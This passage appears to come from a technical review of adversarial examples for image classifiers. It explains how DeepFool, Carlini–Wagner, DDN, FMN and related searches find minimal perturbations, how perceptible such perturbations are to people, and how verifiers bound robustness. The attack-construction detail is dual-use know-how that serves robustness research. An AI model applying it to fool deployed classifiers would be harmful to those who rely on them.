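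PGD's fixed step size can also trap it in a cycle. Suppose one pixel value is at its limit, and the loss would be highest if another changed by 0.013. With steps of 0.01, the change to the second value alternates between 0.01 and 0.02 until the program stops. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that such cycles are common on the edge of the allowed region when the search fails. Without random noise or momentum, a search that returns to an earlier point will repeat itself exactly, so their method stops there. This saved up to 96% of the computation without changing the result.

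The saving matters because the number of steps needed varies widely. An ImageNet network with no special training took a median of three steps to fool at ε = 4/255, but some images need thousands, and at least 1,000 steps are usually recommended for a serious evaluation. Finding the size of the smallest perturbation also requires repeating the run at other values of ε to narrow down the smallest that works.

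### DeepFool

DeepFool, which is two years older than the PGD paper, returns a distance directly. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues started from the linear classifier, for which the shortest route to the decision boundary has an exact formula. At each step, DeepFool pretends that the network is linear, with the score and gradient it has at the current image, and moves to where the boundary would then be. With two classes and a score s(x) that changes sign at the boundary, the update is

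xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − s(xₜ) ∇s(xₜ) / ‖∇s(xₜ)‖₂².

DeepFool computes the step size from the score and the gradient, so there is no step size to tune. The steps get shorter as the score approaches zero, and the search often converges to the boundary without crossing it. DeepFool therefore multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02 at the end to push the image across the boundary.

With more classes, the program computes the gradient of every class score. It divides each wrong class's score gap by the length of the corresponding difference in gradients, and steps towards the class with the smallest result. It chooses again at every step, so the class it steps towards can change.

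An example with only two pixel values, x₁ and x₂, shows what the method does and where it goes wrong. Let the score be

s(x) = x₁² + 4x₂² − 4,

so that the decision boundary is an ellipse, and ignore the usual limits on pixel values. The starting image is (2, 2), outside the ellipse, and its score is 4 + 16 − 4 = 16. The gradient is (2x₁, 8x₂) = (4, 16), with a squared length of 272. The first step is therefore −(16/272) × (4, 16), or about (−0.235, −0.941). The search then continues as follows:

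| Step | Image | Score | Distance from start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 2) | 16 | 0 |
| 1 | (1.765, 1.059) | 3.60 | 0.970 |
| 2 | (1.614, 0.697) | 0.55 | 1.359 |
| 3 | (1.571, 0.623) | 0.02 | 1.442 |
| 4 | (1.569, 0.620) | 0.00 | 1.446 |

The search has found a point on the boundary 1.446 from the start. But the nearest point on the ellipse is about (1.386, 0.721), which is only 1.419 away.

DeepFool misses the closest point on the boundary because each step takes the shortest route from the current image, without reference to the original. It is Newton's method for solving s(x) = 0, and it accepts any solution. At the closest point of a smooth boundary, the line from the original image meets the boundary at a right angle, but at DeepFool's end point the angle is off by about 15 degrees.

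An error of 2% is small, but this ellipse is an easy case. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that the method is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. Every step in this example stops just short of the ellipse, so the final factor of 1.02 is needed here too, and it brings the total to about 1.475.

The sign step does better on this ellipse when the change is measured by L-infinity. Lowering both values by 1.106 reaches the boundary at (0.894, 0.894). No smaller L-infinity change would reach it, because lowering either value always lowers the score. The same perturbation has an L2 length of 1.564, longer than DeepFool's.

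On a 2015 laptop, DeepFool took about 0.1 seconds for an MNIST digit and 1.1 seconds for a CIFAR-10 picture with the larger network. In a later test that allowed 100 steps, it found no adversarial example for about a quarter of MNIST digits. This may be partly because a small gradient in the denominator produces a huge step.

### Carlini and Wagner's method

Carlini and Wagner went back to the penalty form, which keeps the distance from the original image in the objective throughout, and changed almost everything else about it. For a target class t they solve

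minimise ‖r‖₂² + c · f(x + r),

where f is the margin by which the target class trails:

f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ(x′) − zₜ(x′), −κ).

With κ = 0, the usual setting for a minimal perturbation, f falls to 0 when the target class's score matches the highest score among the other classes, and it stays at 0 if the target's score rises further. Only the size term then has any effect, moving the image back towards the original until it reaches the boundary again. If cross-entropy is used instead of f, it keeps falling long after the label has changed, so the optimiser keeps enlarging the perturbation to increase confidence. A positive κ requires some extra confidence, which helps when the example has to fool another network.

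Carlini and Wagner chose this f after trying seven candidates on MNIST. Cross-entropy, which Szegedy's group had used, always succeeded but gave perturbations about a quarter longer. Losses built directly on probabilities often failed because the network is nearly certain of the correct class for most images, so the target's probability is close to zero and barely changes with the pixels. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, a ratio of about half a million. A constant c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large by the end, and the size term no longer has any effect.

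Their second change concerns the pixel limits. They write each pixel value of the altered image as

xᵢ + rᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

and optimise over wᵢ, which can be any real number. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel value always lies between 0 and 1. This lets them use Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step for each variable from recent gradients. Clipping the pixels after every step would interfere with the record of past steps that such optimisers keep. If one instead clips inside the objective, a pixel that has gone past its limit has a gradient of zero and may never come back.

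The change of variables makes nearly black pixels slow to change, because a pixel value p responds to its wᵢ at a rate of 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel but about 0.02 for one at 0.01. In Carlini and Wagner's comparison, clipping after each step did about as well as tanh for the better loss functions, and only clipping inside the objective was clearly worse. Most later methods use clipping instead of tanh.

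The last step is to search for the smallest c that works. To compare losses, "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" used 20 rounds of binary search for each image, with 10,000 Adam steps in each round. The smallest working c would be exactly right if Adam always found the best perturbation r. In practice, this c gave a perturbation within 5% of the best one found with any c for 70% of images, and within 30% for 98%. The paper also suggests starting from several random points near the original image, so that the search is less likely to get stuck in a poor local minimum.

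The L-infinity and L0 norms need different searches. The gradient of the L-infinity norm involves only the largest change, so if two pixels have changed by nearly the same amount, the search can reduce one and then the other without making progress. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold τ, and lower τ by 10% whenever all the changes are below it. For L0, they run the L2 search, permanently restore the pixel whose change helped least, and repeat until the search fails. They measure how much a pixel helped by multiplying its change by its gradient. Restoring the pixel with the smallest change would be simpler, but left 1.5 times as many pixels altered.

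### Letting the radius move

The search for c is the slow part of Carlini and Wagner's method, and no single good value can be chosen in advance. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found that the best c for different MNIST images ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of 65,536. Their method, DDN, does not use c. At each step it fixes the length of the perturbation, called the radius, and it changes the radius between steps according to whether the last image fooled the network.

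Each round of an untargeted DDN search has three parts. The program adds a step of length α to the perturbation, in the direction that raises the loss for the correct label:

r ← r + α g/‖g‖₂.

The attack then multiplies the radius ε by 1 − γ if the current image already fools the network, and by 1 + γ if it doesn't. It rescales the perturbation r to length ε and clips the pixel values. The loss is standard cross-entropy, but dividing the gradient g by ‖g‖₂ removes the changes in gradient size that caused problems for Carlini and Wagner, and only the predicted label determines whether the radius shrinks or grows.

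The ellipse shows why this improves on DeepFool. Starting from DeepFool's end point, one round takes a step of 0.5 in the direction that lowers the score fastest, then shortens the whole perturbation to 99% of its previous length. The result is about (1.483, 0.665), which is inside the ellipse and 1.431 from the start. This removes about half of DeepFool's excess. The gradient step turns the perturbation towards a shorter route, and reducing the radius then shortens it. The perturbation stops turning when it lines up with the gradient, a condition that DeepFool's answer did not meet.

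Rony and colleagues set γ to 0.05 so that 100 steps would be enough to reach the smallest change an image file can store. A hundred reductions of 5% bring a starting radius of 1 down to about 1.5/255. Near the boundary, successes and failures alternate, and each pair multiplies the radius by (1 − γ)(1 + γ) = 0.9975, so the search still converges, though slowly. On MNIST, DDN used 100 gradient computations per image and came within 5% of the perturbation length that Carlini and Wagner's method reached with an average of 54,007. On ImageNet, DDN took under ten minutes for 1,000 images, compared with more than 35 hours for Carlini and Wagner's method.

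DDN works only for L2. Pintor and colleagues extended the idea to L0, L1 and L-infinity in the fast minimum-norm attack, or FMN. It lowers the margin s by which the correct class leads, as in Carlini and Wagner's method, and sets the radius by three rules:

- if no image has fooled the network yet, ε = ‖r‖ₚ + s/‖∇s‖_q;
- if an earlier image did but the current one doesn't, ε ← ε(1 + γ);
- if the current image does, ε becomes ε(1 − γ) or the length of the best perturbation so far, whichever is smaller.

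The first rule adds the estimated distance to the boundary, which is the margin divided by the dual norm of the gradient, as for a linear classifier. On the ellipse, it gives a first radius of 0.970, the length of DeepFool's first step. Both γ and the step size shrink along a cosine curve during the run, so the search swings widely around the boundary at first and then settles.

FMN also treats the radius as an upper limit, shortening the perturbation only if it is too long. DDN rescales every perturbation to exactly the set length, which under L0 or L1 would prevent the search from exploring properly. Under L0, where ε is a number of pixel values, FMN keeps the ε largest changes and sets the others to zero.

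The newest method in this family, APGD-min (Scionis and colleagues, July 2026), adapts Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, to look for the smallest perturbation in a single run. It takes its first radius from the same boundary estimate as FMN. After each success, it shrinks the radius towards the length of the smallest successful perturbation so far, and after each failure it widens the radius. The step size changes in proportion to the radius, so the search doesn't keep jumping across a small region. At set checkpoints, the program can also halve the step size and return to the best adversarial example so far.

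It's unclear how much APGD's adaptive step size contributes. Scionis and colleagues count APGD among the best methods for L1 and L-infinity, but Doldo and colleagues found that under L-infinity it often did no better than PGD with a fixed step size.

### What makes a search stop short

All these methods search locally. If the nearest wrongly labelled image lies in one direction from the original image, behind a small rise in the correct class's margin, and a more distant one lies in another direction, down a steady slope, a search that follows the slope will report the longer distance. FMN can move along the boundary it has reached, but it can't jump to a closer part elsewhere.

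Flat gradients can stop a search before it starts. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the correct class's score is p − 1, where p is the probability of that class. For the bus picture, with p = 0.87, it is −0.13. If the network multiplied all its scores by 100, giving 500, 300 and 100 instead of 5, 3 and 1, the label and the decision boundary would stay the same, but p would differ from 1 by only about 10⁻⁸⁷. The 32-bit numbers that most programs use can't represent anything smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computed gradient would be exactly zero and the search wouldn't change any pixels.

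Carlini and Wagner encountered this problem in networks trained by defensive distillation, which made the class scores roughly 100 times larger. L-BFGS failed on these networks when it minimised cross-entropy, but worked when they used the score margin as the objective instead. In principle, a targeted search should avoid the problem, because the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the target class's score is close to −1 when that class has almost no probability. But a program loses this gradient too if it rounds the target's probability to zero before taking the logarithm.

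A poorly chosen step size is harder to notice, because the search usually still returns an adversarial example, but one farther from the original image than necessary. Good step sizes also differ between norms. FMN measures its steps by L2 length, and a step of length 1 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by only 0.018. Pintor and colleagues therefore tried initial steps of 10 to 1,000 for L-infinity, compared with 1 to 10 for the other norms. *HO-FMN* (2024) extends this tuning to FMN's loss, optimiser and step-size schedule.

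An attack's settings can greatly affect the size of the perturbation it finds. Pintor and colleagues ran an L0 attack by Brendel and Bethge, which follows the decision boundary, on Mądry's MNIST network. The median perturbation changed 8 pixels when they took the best of several runs with different settings for each image, but 152 when they used one setting for all images. For the FMN attack, the figures were 9 and 33. The 152-pixel result alone would have made the network look very robust to sparse changes.

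No single run is reliable, so evaluators in 2026 combine many. The usual standard is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four fixed-budget tests: APGD with two different losses; FAB, a boundary method that uses linear approximations much as DeepFool does; and Square, which uses no gradients. Scionis and colleagues instead used seven minimum-norm methods. These were DDN, FMN, APGD-min, three methods that adjust a constant like c during the search and so need no binary search, and one method specialised in L0.

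They then used an algorithm to choose the combination that gave the shortest distances with a total of 12,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image. It picked APGD-min for every norm that method supports and FMN for every norm except L2, and it never picked DDN. L-BFGS, the fast gradient sign method, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's method were not among the candidates, although FMN still uses the score margin and the step to a linearised boundary.

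Depending on the norm, repeat searches used between 72% and 85% of the 12,000 passes. Some started from random points. Others targeted the highest-scoring wrong classes one at a time, because targeting a specific class can lead the search to a part of the decision boundary that the untargeted gradient would have steered it away from. These targeted searches kept any misclassified image they found, whatever its label.

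## What "visually unchanged" means

Papers on adversarial examples often describe a small perturbation as invisible, which conflates three claims: the perturbation is small in some norm, a viewer can't see it, and the correct label hasn't changed.

Moving a photograph one pixel to the left changes nearly every pixel value, but hardly anyone will notice. If neighbouring values typically differ by 0.05, the shift changes a 224 × 224 colour photograph by about 0.05 × √(224 × 224 × 3) ≈ 19 in L2, nearly eight times the average perturbation that fooled AlexNet. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) uses such shifts, and slight rotations, to argue against measuring visual change with norms. It also gives the opposite case, in which removing an important edge changes what people see but is only a small change in the norm.

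A small perturbation can also be visible without changing the correct label. Turning one pixel white in a black night sky is a perturbation with an L2 length of only √3 (about 1.73). Anyone can spot the pixel, but the picture still shows a sky. We can safely infer only that an invisible change can't alter the correct label, and even that assumes that human judgement determines the correct label.

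### What the usual budgets allow

Most tests limit how much any one pixel value can change. The usual limits are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, so each value can move by up to eight or four of the 256 levels in an 8-bit file, respectively. MNIST tests often allow 0.3, or about 76 levels.

| Budget | Largest change to one value | Greatest L2 length |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity 0.3 | 76 levels | 8.4 |
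| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 8 levels | 1.74 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 4 levels | 6.09 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 127 levels | 0.5 |
| Any colour image, one pixel (L0) | 255 levels | 1.73 |

Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by eight levels has almost the same L2 norm as turning one pixel from black to white. The first change looks like faint grain and the second like a speck.

An L1 limit allows even more variety in how a perturbation looks. On ImageNet, an L1 budget of 20 allows 20 values to go from zero to full brightness, or 5,100 values to move by one level each. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) capped the change to any single value in three L1 attacks. In all 18 combinations of attack, ordinary network and data set they tested, a cap of 32 levels or lower preserved at least 95% of the attack's success. The largest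 change to any value typically fell by 80%. Even for one attack on one network, then, L1 length is a poor guide to what a perturbation looks like.

Saving an image rounds each value to the nearest grey level, which can erase one perturbation but leave another of the same L2 length almost unchanged. If every value of a 224-pixel photograph changes by 0.49 levels, the perturbation has an L2 length of about 0.75 on a 0-to-1 scale, and rounding removes it. A perturbation of the same length concentrated in one value changes that value by 190 levels, and rounding alters the change by at most half a level.

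The famous panda is a borderline case. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, say that its perturbation is too small to save in an 8-bit file, whereas the original paper equates it with the smallest step such a file can store. These statements nearly agree if GoogLeNet's pixel scale ran from −1 to 1, because one level was then 0.0078 and the perturbation of 0.007 was about 0.9 levels. Rounding to the nearest level would keep the perturbation, but always rounding down would lose every upward change and keep the downward ones.

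### How large a change people notice

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) includes a survey of 330 people. They looked at photographs of birds, some clean and some with perturbations of 1, 2, 4 or 8 levels, and judged whether each was perturbed. They detected over 80% of the perturbations at 8 levels and a majority at 4, but did poorly at 1 and 2. They had seen examples first, so these results apply to alert viewers. The usual ImageNet budget is about where such viewers begin to notice perturbations, at least in bird photographs.

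Whether people notice a perturbation depends on more than the size of the budget. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested perturbations made to fool vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. Participants sorted 50 pictures, half of them perturbed, into "perturbed" and "clean". They flagged 42% of the perturbed pictures at a budget of 16 levels and about 27% at 8, far fewer than in the bird survey at the same size.

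In a second test, ten people each saw 40 pictures and picked the 20 that looked most perturbed. All 40 were perturbed by up to 16 levels, ten by each of four methods. Participants picked 84% of the pictures made by one method, 54% of those made by another and about 30% of those made by the other two. Since everyone had to pick half the pictures, the average was bound to be 50%, and a picture that wasn't picked may still have looked perturbed. But the ranking shows that perturbations with the same limit can differ greatly in how noticeable they are.

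### Carrying a label to nearby images

According to Goodfellow, the norm limit ε is meant to spare researchers from having people label every altered image. If ε is small enough that no perturbation within it changes what a picture shows, every altered image keeps the original's label. Goodfellow recommends the largest ε that still preserves the classes, because it lets researchers test more of image space. He calls it a "common misconception" that the perturbations are meant to be imperceptible.

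A norm suits this purpose if it gives larger distances to changes that alter the class than to changes that don't. To check this on MNIST, Goodfellow looked for the closest pairs of digits from different classes, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s. He then compared the distances within these pairs to the distance between a 4 and a copy of it with random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel.

| Pair | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
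|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7, closest in L0 | 63 | 35.0 | 4.86 | 1.0 |
| 7 and 9, closest in L1 | 91 | 19.9 | 3.21 | 0.996 |
| 4 and 9, closest in L2 | 110 | 21.7 | 2.83 | 1.0 |
| 4 and 9, closest in L-infinity | 121 | 34.0 | 3.82 | 0.76 |
| 4 and a noisy copy | 784 | 116.0 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

In L2, the noisy 4 is 4.8 away from the original, while the closest 4 and 9 are only 2.83 apart. An L2 limit loose enough to allow the noise would also allow a change of digit. The noise is also the larger change in L0 and L1, but in L-infinity it is the smaller one, which is the correct order.

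L2 adds up the noise from all 784 pixels. Noise spread evenly between −0.3 and 0.3 has a root-mean-square size of 0.3/√3 = 0.173, and multiplying by √784 = 28 gives about 4.85. Turning a 4 into a 9 takes large changes to far fewer pixels. An L-infinity limit prevents this by stopping an attacker from fully drawing or erasing a stroke. Goodfellow grants that L0 and L1 do better on other examples, and he mainly wants to discourage the use of L2.

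His table also puts a ceiling on the budget. The image halfway between that 4 and that 9 is within 1.42 of both in L2, and no classifier can give it both labels, so a perfect score is impossible at that budget. For L-infinity, the ceiling is half of 0.76, or 0.38, which is above the customary 0.3. The true ceilings may be lower, since a 4 can stop being a 4 before it is halfway to the nearest 9 in the data set. Carlini and Wagner's average L2 perturbation for the hardest target label on MNIST was 6.03, more than twice the distance between this 4 and this 9, so a norm of that size doesn't guarantee that the digit is unchanged.

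### What counts as an adversarial example

If the limit on the size of the change only serves to keep the original label correct, the definition of an adversarial example need not mention small changes. Goodfellow's broad definition doesn't mention them and covers any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake. Mistakes are judged against the correct answer rather than human perception, since people also make mistakes and fall for illusions. The definition includes failed attempts because the error rate on adversarial examples would otherwise be 100% by definition.

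Elsayed and colleagues had a practical reason to adopt this definition, because they wanted to make adversarial examples for people. Such examples could not exist if the term required people to see no change in the image or to reject the wrong label.

The original, narrower definition captures what surprised people in 2013. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, including Goodfellow, still describe the intriguing property as a subtle change that a viewer might dismiss as noise. The broad definition leaves out this subtlety. It also requires a correct answer for every image, which is difficult because a perturbed photograph is no longer a photograph of any real scene. Elsayed and colleagues discuss this difficulty and fall back on the label people gave the original image. In practice, the broad definition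 therefore often still depends on small perturbations.

### Distances modelled on perception

Another response to the failures of norms is to limit perturbations with a distance measure based on human perception. Such a limit could allow changes that are very large when measured by a norm. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) studied adversarial images with altered colours or textures and no norm limit. In its test, 598 online workers saw an original and an altered picture for three seconds and chose the realistic one. They chose the altered picture 47.6% of the time for one method and 43.3% for the other, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the two apart.

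The best-known candidate is LPIPS, which feeds both images to a neural network and measures the distance between their internal activations. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used it to limit perturbations. In a study with seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths, LPIPS distances computed with AlexNet correlated well with how often people noticed the change.

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) asked people to judge when an image had become just noticeably different. Their judgements didn't match pixel norms, distances between network activations, or SSIM, a standard formula for structural similarity. The pixel 3-norm, which lies between L2 and L-infinity, came closest but still varied a lot. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) also rejected the usual norms as measures of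 visual similarity, and built a database of people's ratings to test fifteen possible replacements.

A more basic weakness of LPIPS is that it relies on the kind of network that adversarial examples fool. Szegedy's group changed AlexNet's output with perturbations of less than two grey levels, so AlexNet's activations may change a lot when a person sees no difference. A search could presumably also find a visible change that barely affects the activations. LPIPS is also awkward to use as a limit, because a program can't enforce it by simply clipping each value, as it can with L-infinity.

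Shirian and colleagues found that capping the largest change could lower LPIPS, but they don't treat that as evidence that people can't see the perturbation. Goodfellow doubts that researchers should look for a model of human perceptual distance unless it helps them label more images or represent a real threat better.

### Showing people the networks' perturbations

Nobody can compute an input gradient for the human visual system, so experimenters make perturbations for networks and test whether they also affect people. Elsayed and colleagues optimised theirs against ten ImageNet networks at once, each with an added layer that blurs the image roughly as the eye does. They let each pixel value change by up to 32 levels, which is visible on a screen.

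Their 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing random patterns, and chose between two classes such as "cat" and "dog". At that speed people make mistakes even on clean pictures, so a small effect can be detected. As a control, the experimenters flipped the same perturbation upside down before adding it. The flipped version has the same size and texture, but it changed the labels that two test networks gave to fewer than 1.5% of images.

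In the cat-and-dog sessions, 29 of 35 participants were less accurate on the adversarial pictures than on clean ones, and 22 of 35 were less accurate than on the flipped controls. Veerabadran and colleagues describe an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, probably based on the same data. They report that the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the control.

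Elsayed and colleagues also ran trials in which neither answer was right. For example, they might perturb an image of an airplane towards "dog", by up to 40 levels, and offer only "cat" and "dog" as answers. Participants chose the perturbation's target class more often than chance, which a loss of picture quality alone would not easily explain. Given unlimited time, people generally still recognised the original object.

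Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, let people take their time and asked them to guess the network's label. Their first experiment used 48 "fooling images", patterns that don't depict anything but that AlexNet labels as objects such as a bagel. Participants picked AlexNet's label over a random one 74% of the time. In a later experiment with perturbed handwritten digits, 89% of participants guessed the network's wrong digit more often than chance. The 89% includes everyone who beat chance by any margin, so it is weak evidence of how often participants matched the network.

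Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the agreement was weak and that people were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour and from the few answers available. In experiments that controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell to near chance.

Most of these images had visible changes. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could find the gibbon in the panda picture. They suggest that the reason may be the eye's limited sharpness and contrast sensitivity, rather than how people sort objects into categories. If so, the fact that the smallest perturbations don't fool people is weak evidence that human and machine categories differ.

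Veerabadran and colleagues came closest to the original phenomenon. They used perturbations of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels and let people look for as long as they liked. In each trial, they showed two altered copies of one photograph and asked which looked more like a certain class. They asked this even if the question made little sense, such as which copy of an omelette photograph looked more like a cat.

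In one experiment, 389 participants compared two copies of an image, one perturbed towards the class in the question and the other towards a different class. At 2 levels, participants chose the copy perturbed towards the class in the question 52% of the time. A network that was not used to make the perturbations chose that copy 85.3% of the time.

Participants gave different answers for the same pair depending on which class the question named, so they were not simply choosing the more distorted copy. The other two experiments gave similar results. One used a mirrored perturbation as the control, and the other compared a copy made more typical of its true class with one made less typical. Averaged over the four perturbation sizes, the bias was roughly 3 to 7 percentage points across the three experiments. When participants classified one picture at a time, they made few errors even at 16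 levels. So the perturbations influence people slightly, in the direction the networks predict, without changing what the picture shows.

### Perturbations computed on robust models

The effect on people is much larger when the perturbations come from robust models. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, allowed perturbations with an L2 length of 30 on 224-pixel photographs, a root-mean-square change of about 20 levels. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. When the perturbation came from a robust model, they chose an animal other than the original about 90% of the time. When it aimed at a particular animal, they chose that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Perturbations of the same length from an ordinary network had very little effect. Varying the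 viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

Gaziv and colleagues present this as a weakness in human vision. One could equally say that if most people now see a photograph of a dog as a frog, it has become a picture of a frog. Either way, random noise of length 30 leaves people's judgements intact, so testing a budget with noise can badly overestimate how much an image can change and still keep its label. A length of 30 is also less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, about 130.

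The same method can also make a picture easier for people to recognise. Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (*L-WISE*, 2024) used a robust model to alter pictures of animals so that the correct class scored higher, and people named the animals more accurately. They then trained novices to recognise moth species, skin lesions and colon tissue, using enhanced pictures and starting with easy ones. On unaltered test pictures, the novices' accuracy above chance was 33% to 72% higher than a control group's.

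Evidence from brains supports the same conclusion, but there is less of it. In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan and colleagues (2020) altered pictures of faces to make human faces pass for monkey faces and vice versa. The changes shifted the responses of monkey neurons and people's judgements, while untargeted noise of the same size had little effect. Veerabadran and colleagues object that these changes weren't subtle.

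In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) perturbed the input images of networks fitted to predict brain scans. The perturbations had an L2 length of 5, or about 3 levels root-mean-square, which a small pilot study found was too small to see. They changed the predictions of ordinary networks far more than those of robust ones. Nobody scanned people looking at the altered images, so these findings about the models still need to be tested on brains.

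In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) found that robust models can still disagree widely with people about what an image shows. They took four robust ImageNet classifiers, all trained at 4/255, and used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two of the four disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to target it, while the majority choice of other participants matched people's choices at least 85% of the time.

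The average over the four classifiers had to be 50%, because the two used to make each picture always gave opposite answers. One classifier could still have done much better than the others, but none did. Seventeen other robust models that weren't used to make the pictures agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% between two participants. Training against small perturbations gave the models no direct guidance on these pictures, which weren't small alterations of photographs. A robust model can share some of people's sensitivities to changes near a photograph and still have different category boundaries from theirs.

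### What remains of "unchanged to humans"

For ordinary networks, the original claim holds up well at one or two grey levels. In the bird study, a ResNet50 network without adversarial training labelled 73.7% of clean photographs correctly, but only 0.15% when an attacker could change each value by one level. People struggled to tell pictures perturbed by that amount from clean ones. Such small changes may still have some effect on people, given the 52% that Veerabadran and colleagues measured at two levels, but a bias that appears only when people are forced to compare two pictures is a much smaller effect than seeing a different bird.

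Fooling a robust model usually takes a larger perturbation, often one large enough for people to notice. When the change is visible, the image's correct label must stay the same. Limiting the perturbation's norm can't guarantee this at every size, and perturbations computed on robust models are the most likely to change the correct label. When the allowed perturbation is large, researchers therefore need people to look at the altered images and say what they show.

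## How far the nearest misclassified image is, and how far training moves it

The distance a search returns is only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest misclassified image. A lower bound requires a proof that the network correctly labels every image within some distance of the original. If a search finds a misclassified image at distance 0.9, and a proof covers every image within 0.6, the nearest misclassified image is between 0.6 and 0.9 away.

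The share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under every attack tried at a given budget is an upper bound on its robust accuracy. The share proven to stay correctly labelled under any change within that budget is a lower bound. For most large networks, researchers have only the upper bound.

### Multiplying the Lipschitz constants

Szegedy and colleagues tried the simplest kind of proof in 2013. The Lipschitz constant of a layer is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If layer k has the constant Lₖ, a perturbation r changes that layer's output by at most Lₖ‖r‖₂, and the next layer can stretch the result again. The class scores as a whole therefore change by at most L‖r‖₂, where

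L = L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K.

For a fully connected layer, the largest singular value of the weight matrix is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, which is the most the layer can multiply the distance between two inputs. A Fourier transform gives a similar bound for a convolutional layer. ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, never increase the distance between two inputs, and neither does max pooling.

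AlexNet's five convolutional layers have bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and its three fully connected layers have 3.12, 4 and 4. Their product is

2.75 × 10 × 7 × 7.5 × 11 × 3.12 × 4 × 4 = 792,792.

Suppose the correct class scores at least 10 higher than every other class. The gap between two scores can change by at most √2 times the change in the whole list of scores, so no perturbation shorter than 10/(√2 × 792,792), or about 0.000009, can change the label. Changing one pixel value by one grey level is a perturbation of length 0.0039, more than 400 times as long. The bound is useless in practice, since it can't rule out that the smallest change an image file can store would alter the label. The search on AlexNet found perturbations with a length of about 2.5, so the upper bound on the distance to the nearest misclassified image is about 280,000 times the lower bound.

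The product is so large because it is how much the perturbation would grow if every layer stretched it as much as possible. For example, one layer might multiply one value by 10 and another by 0.1, and the next layer might do the reverse. Each has a Lipschitz constant of 10, so the product is 100, but together they leave every input unchanged. Szegedy and colleagues point out that a small enough bound would rule out adversarial examples, but a large one doesn't imply that they exist. They suggest penalising the bounds during training.

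### Exact distances for ReLU networks

Exact methods account for how the layers interact. A ReLU unit with input a outputs max(0, a), so it is either on and passes a through, or off and outputs zero. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is linear, and finding the smallest L-infinity perturbation that changes the label is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. But a network with 300 ReLU units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

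In 2017, Katz and colleagues built a solver called Reluplex that starts without fixing any units and splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to. Tjeng and colleagues instead wrote the problem as a mixed-integer programme, in which some variables must be whole numbers. If a unit's input a lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, four inequalities describe its output y exactly:

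y ≥ 0, y ≥ a, y ≤ u·d, y ≤ a − l(1 − d), with d equal to 0 or 1.

Setting d = 1 forces y = a, and setting d = 0 forces y = 0. If the solver can show that a never changes sign within the allowed region, that unit doesn't need a variable d. A larger region usually leaves more units that need one, which makes the problem harder.

Many current verifiers combine quick bounds with splitting the problem into cases. Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1, two units compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. Each unit can reach 1, so a quick bound allows an output of 2. But the two units can't both be positive. If the verifier treats x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 separately, it gets the correct maximum of 1 in each case. One split is therefore enough to prove that the output stays below 1.5. In a large network, each split can double the remaining work.

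Exact solvers can also be used to measure how close searches come to the smallest perturbation. Carlini, Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to find provably minimal perturbations for a small MNIST network. Carlini and Wagner's search had found perturbations only slightly longer than these. Carlini, Katz and colleagues also proved that adversarial training had increased the minimal distance by a factor of 4.2. This is strong evidence that training can move the decision boundary, though only for a small network and a small number of digits.

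### What verifiers can handle

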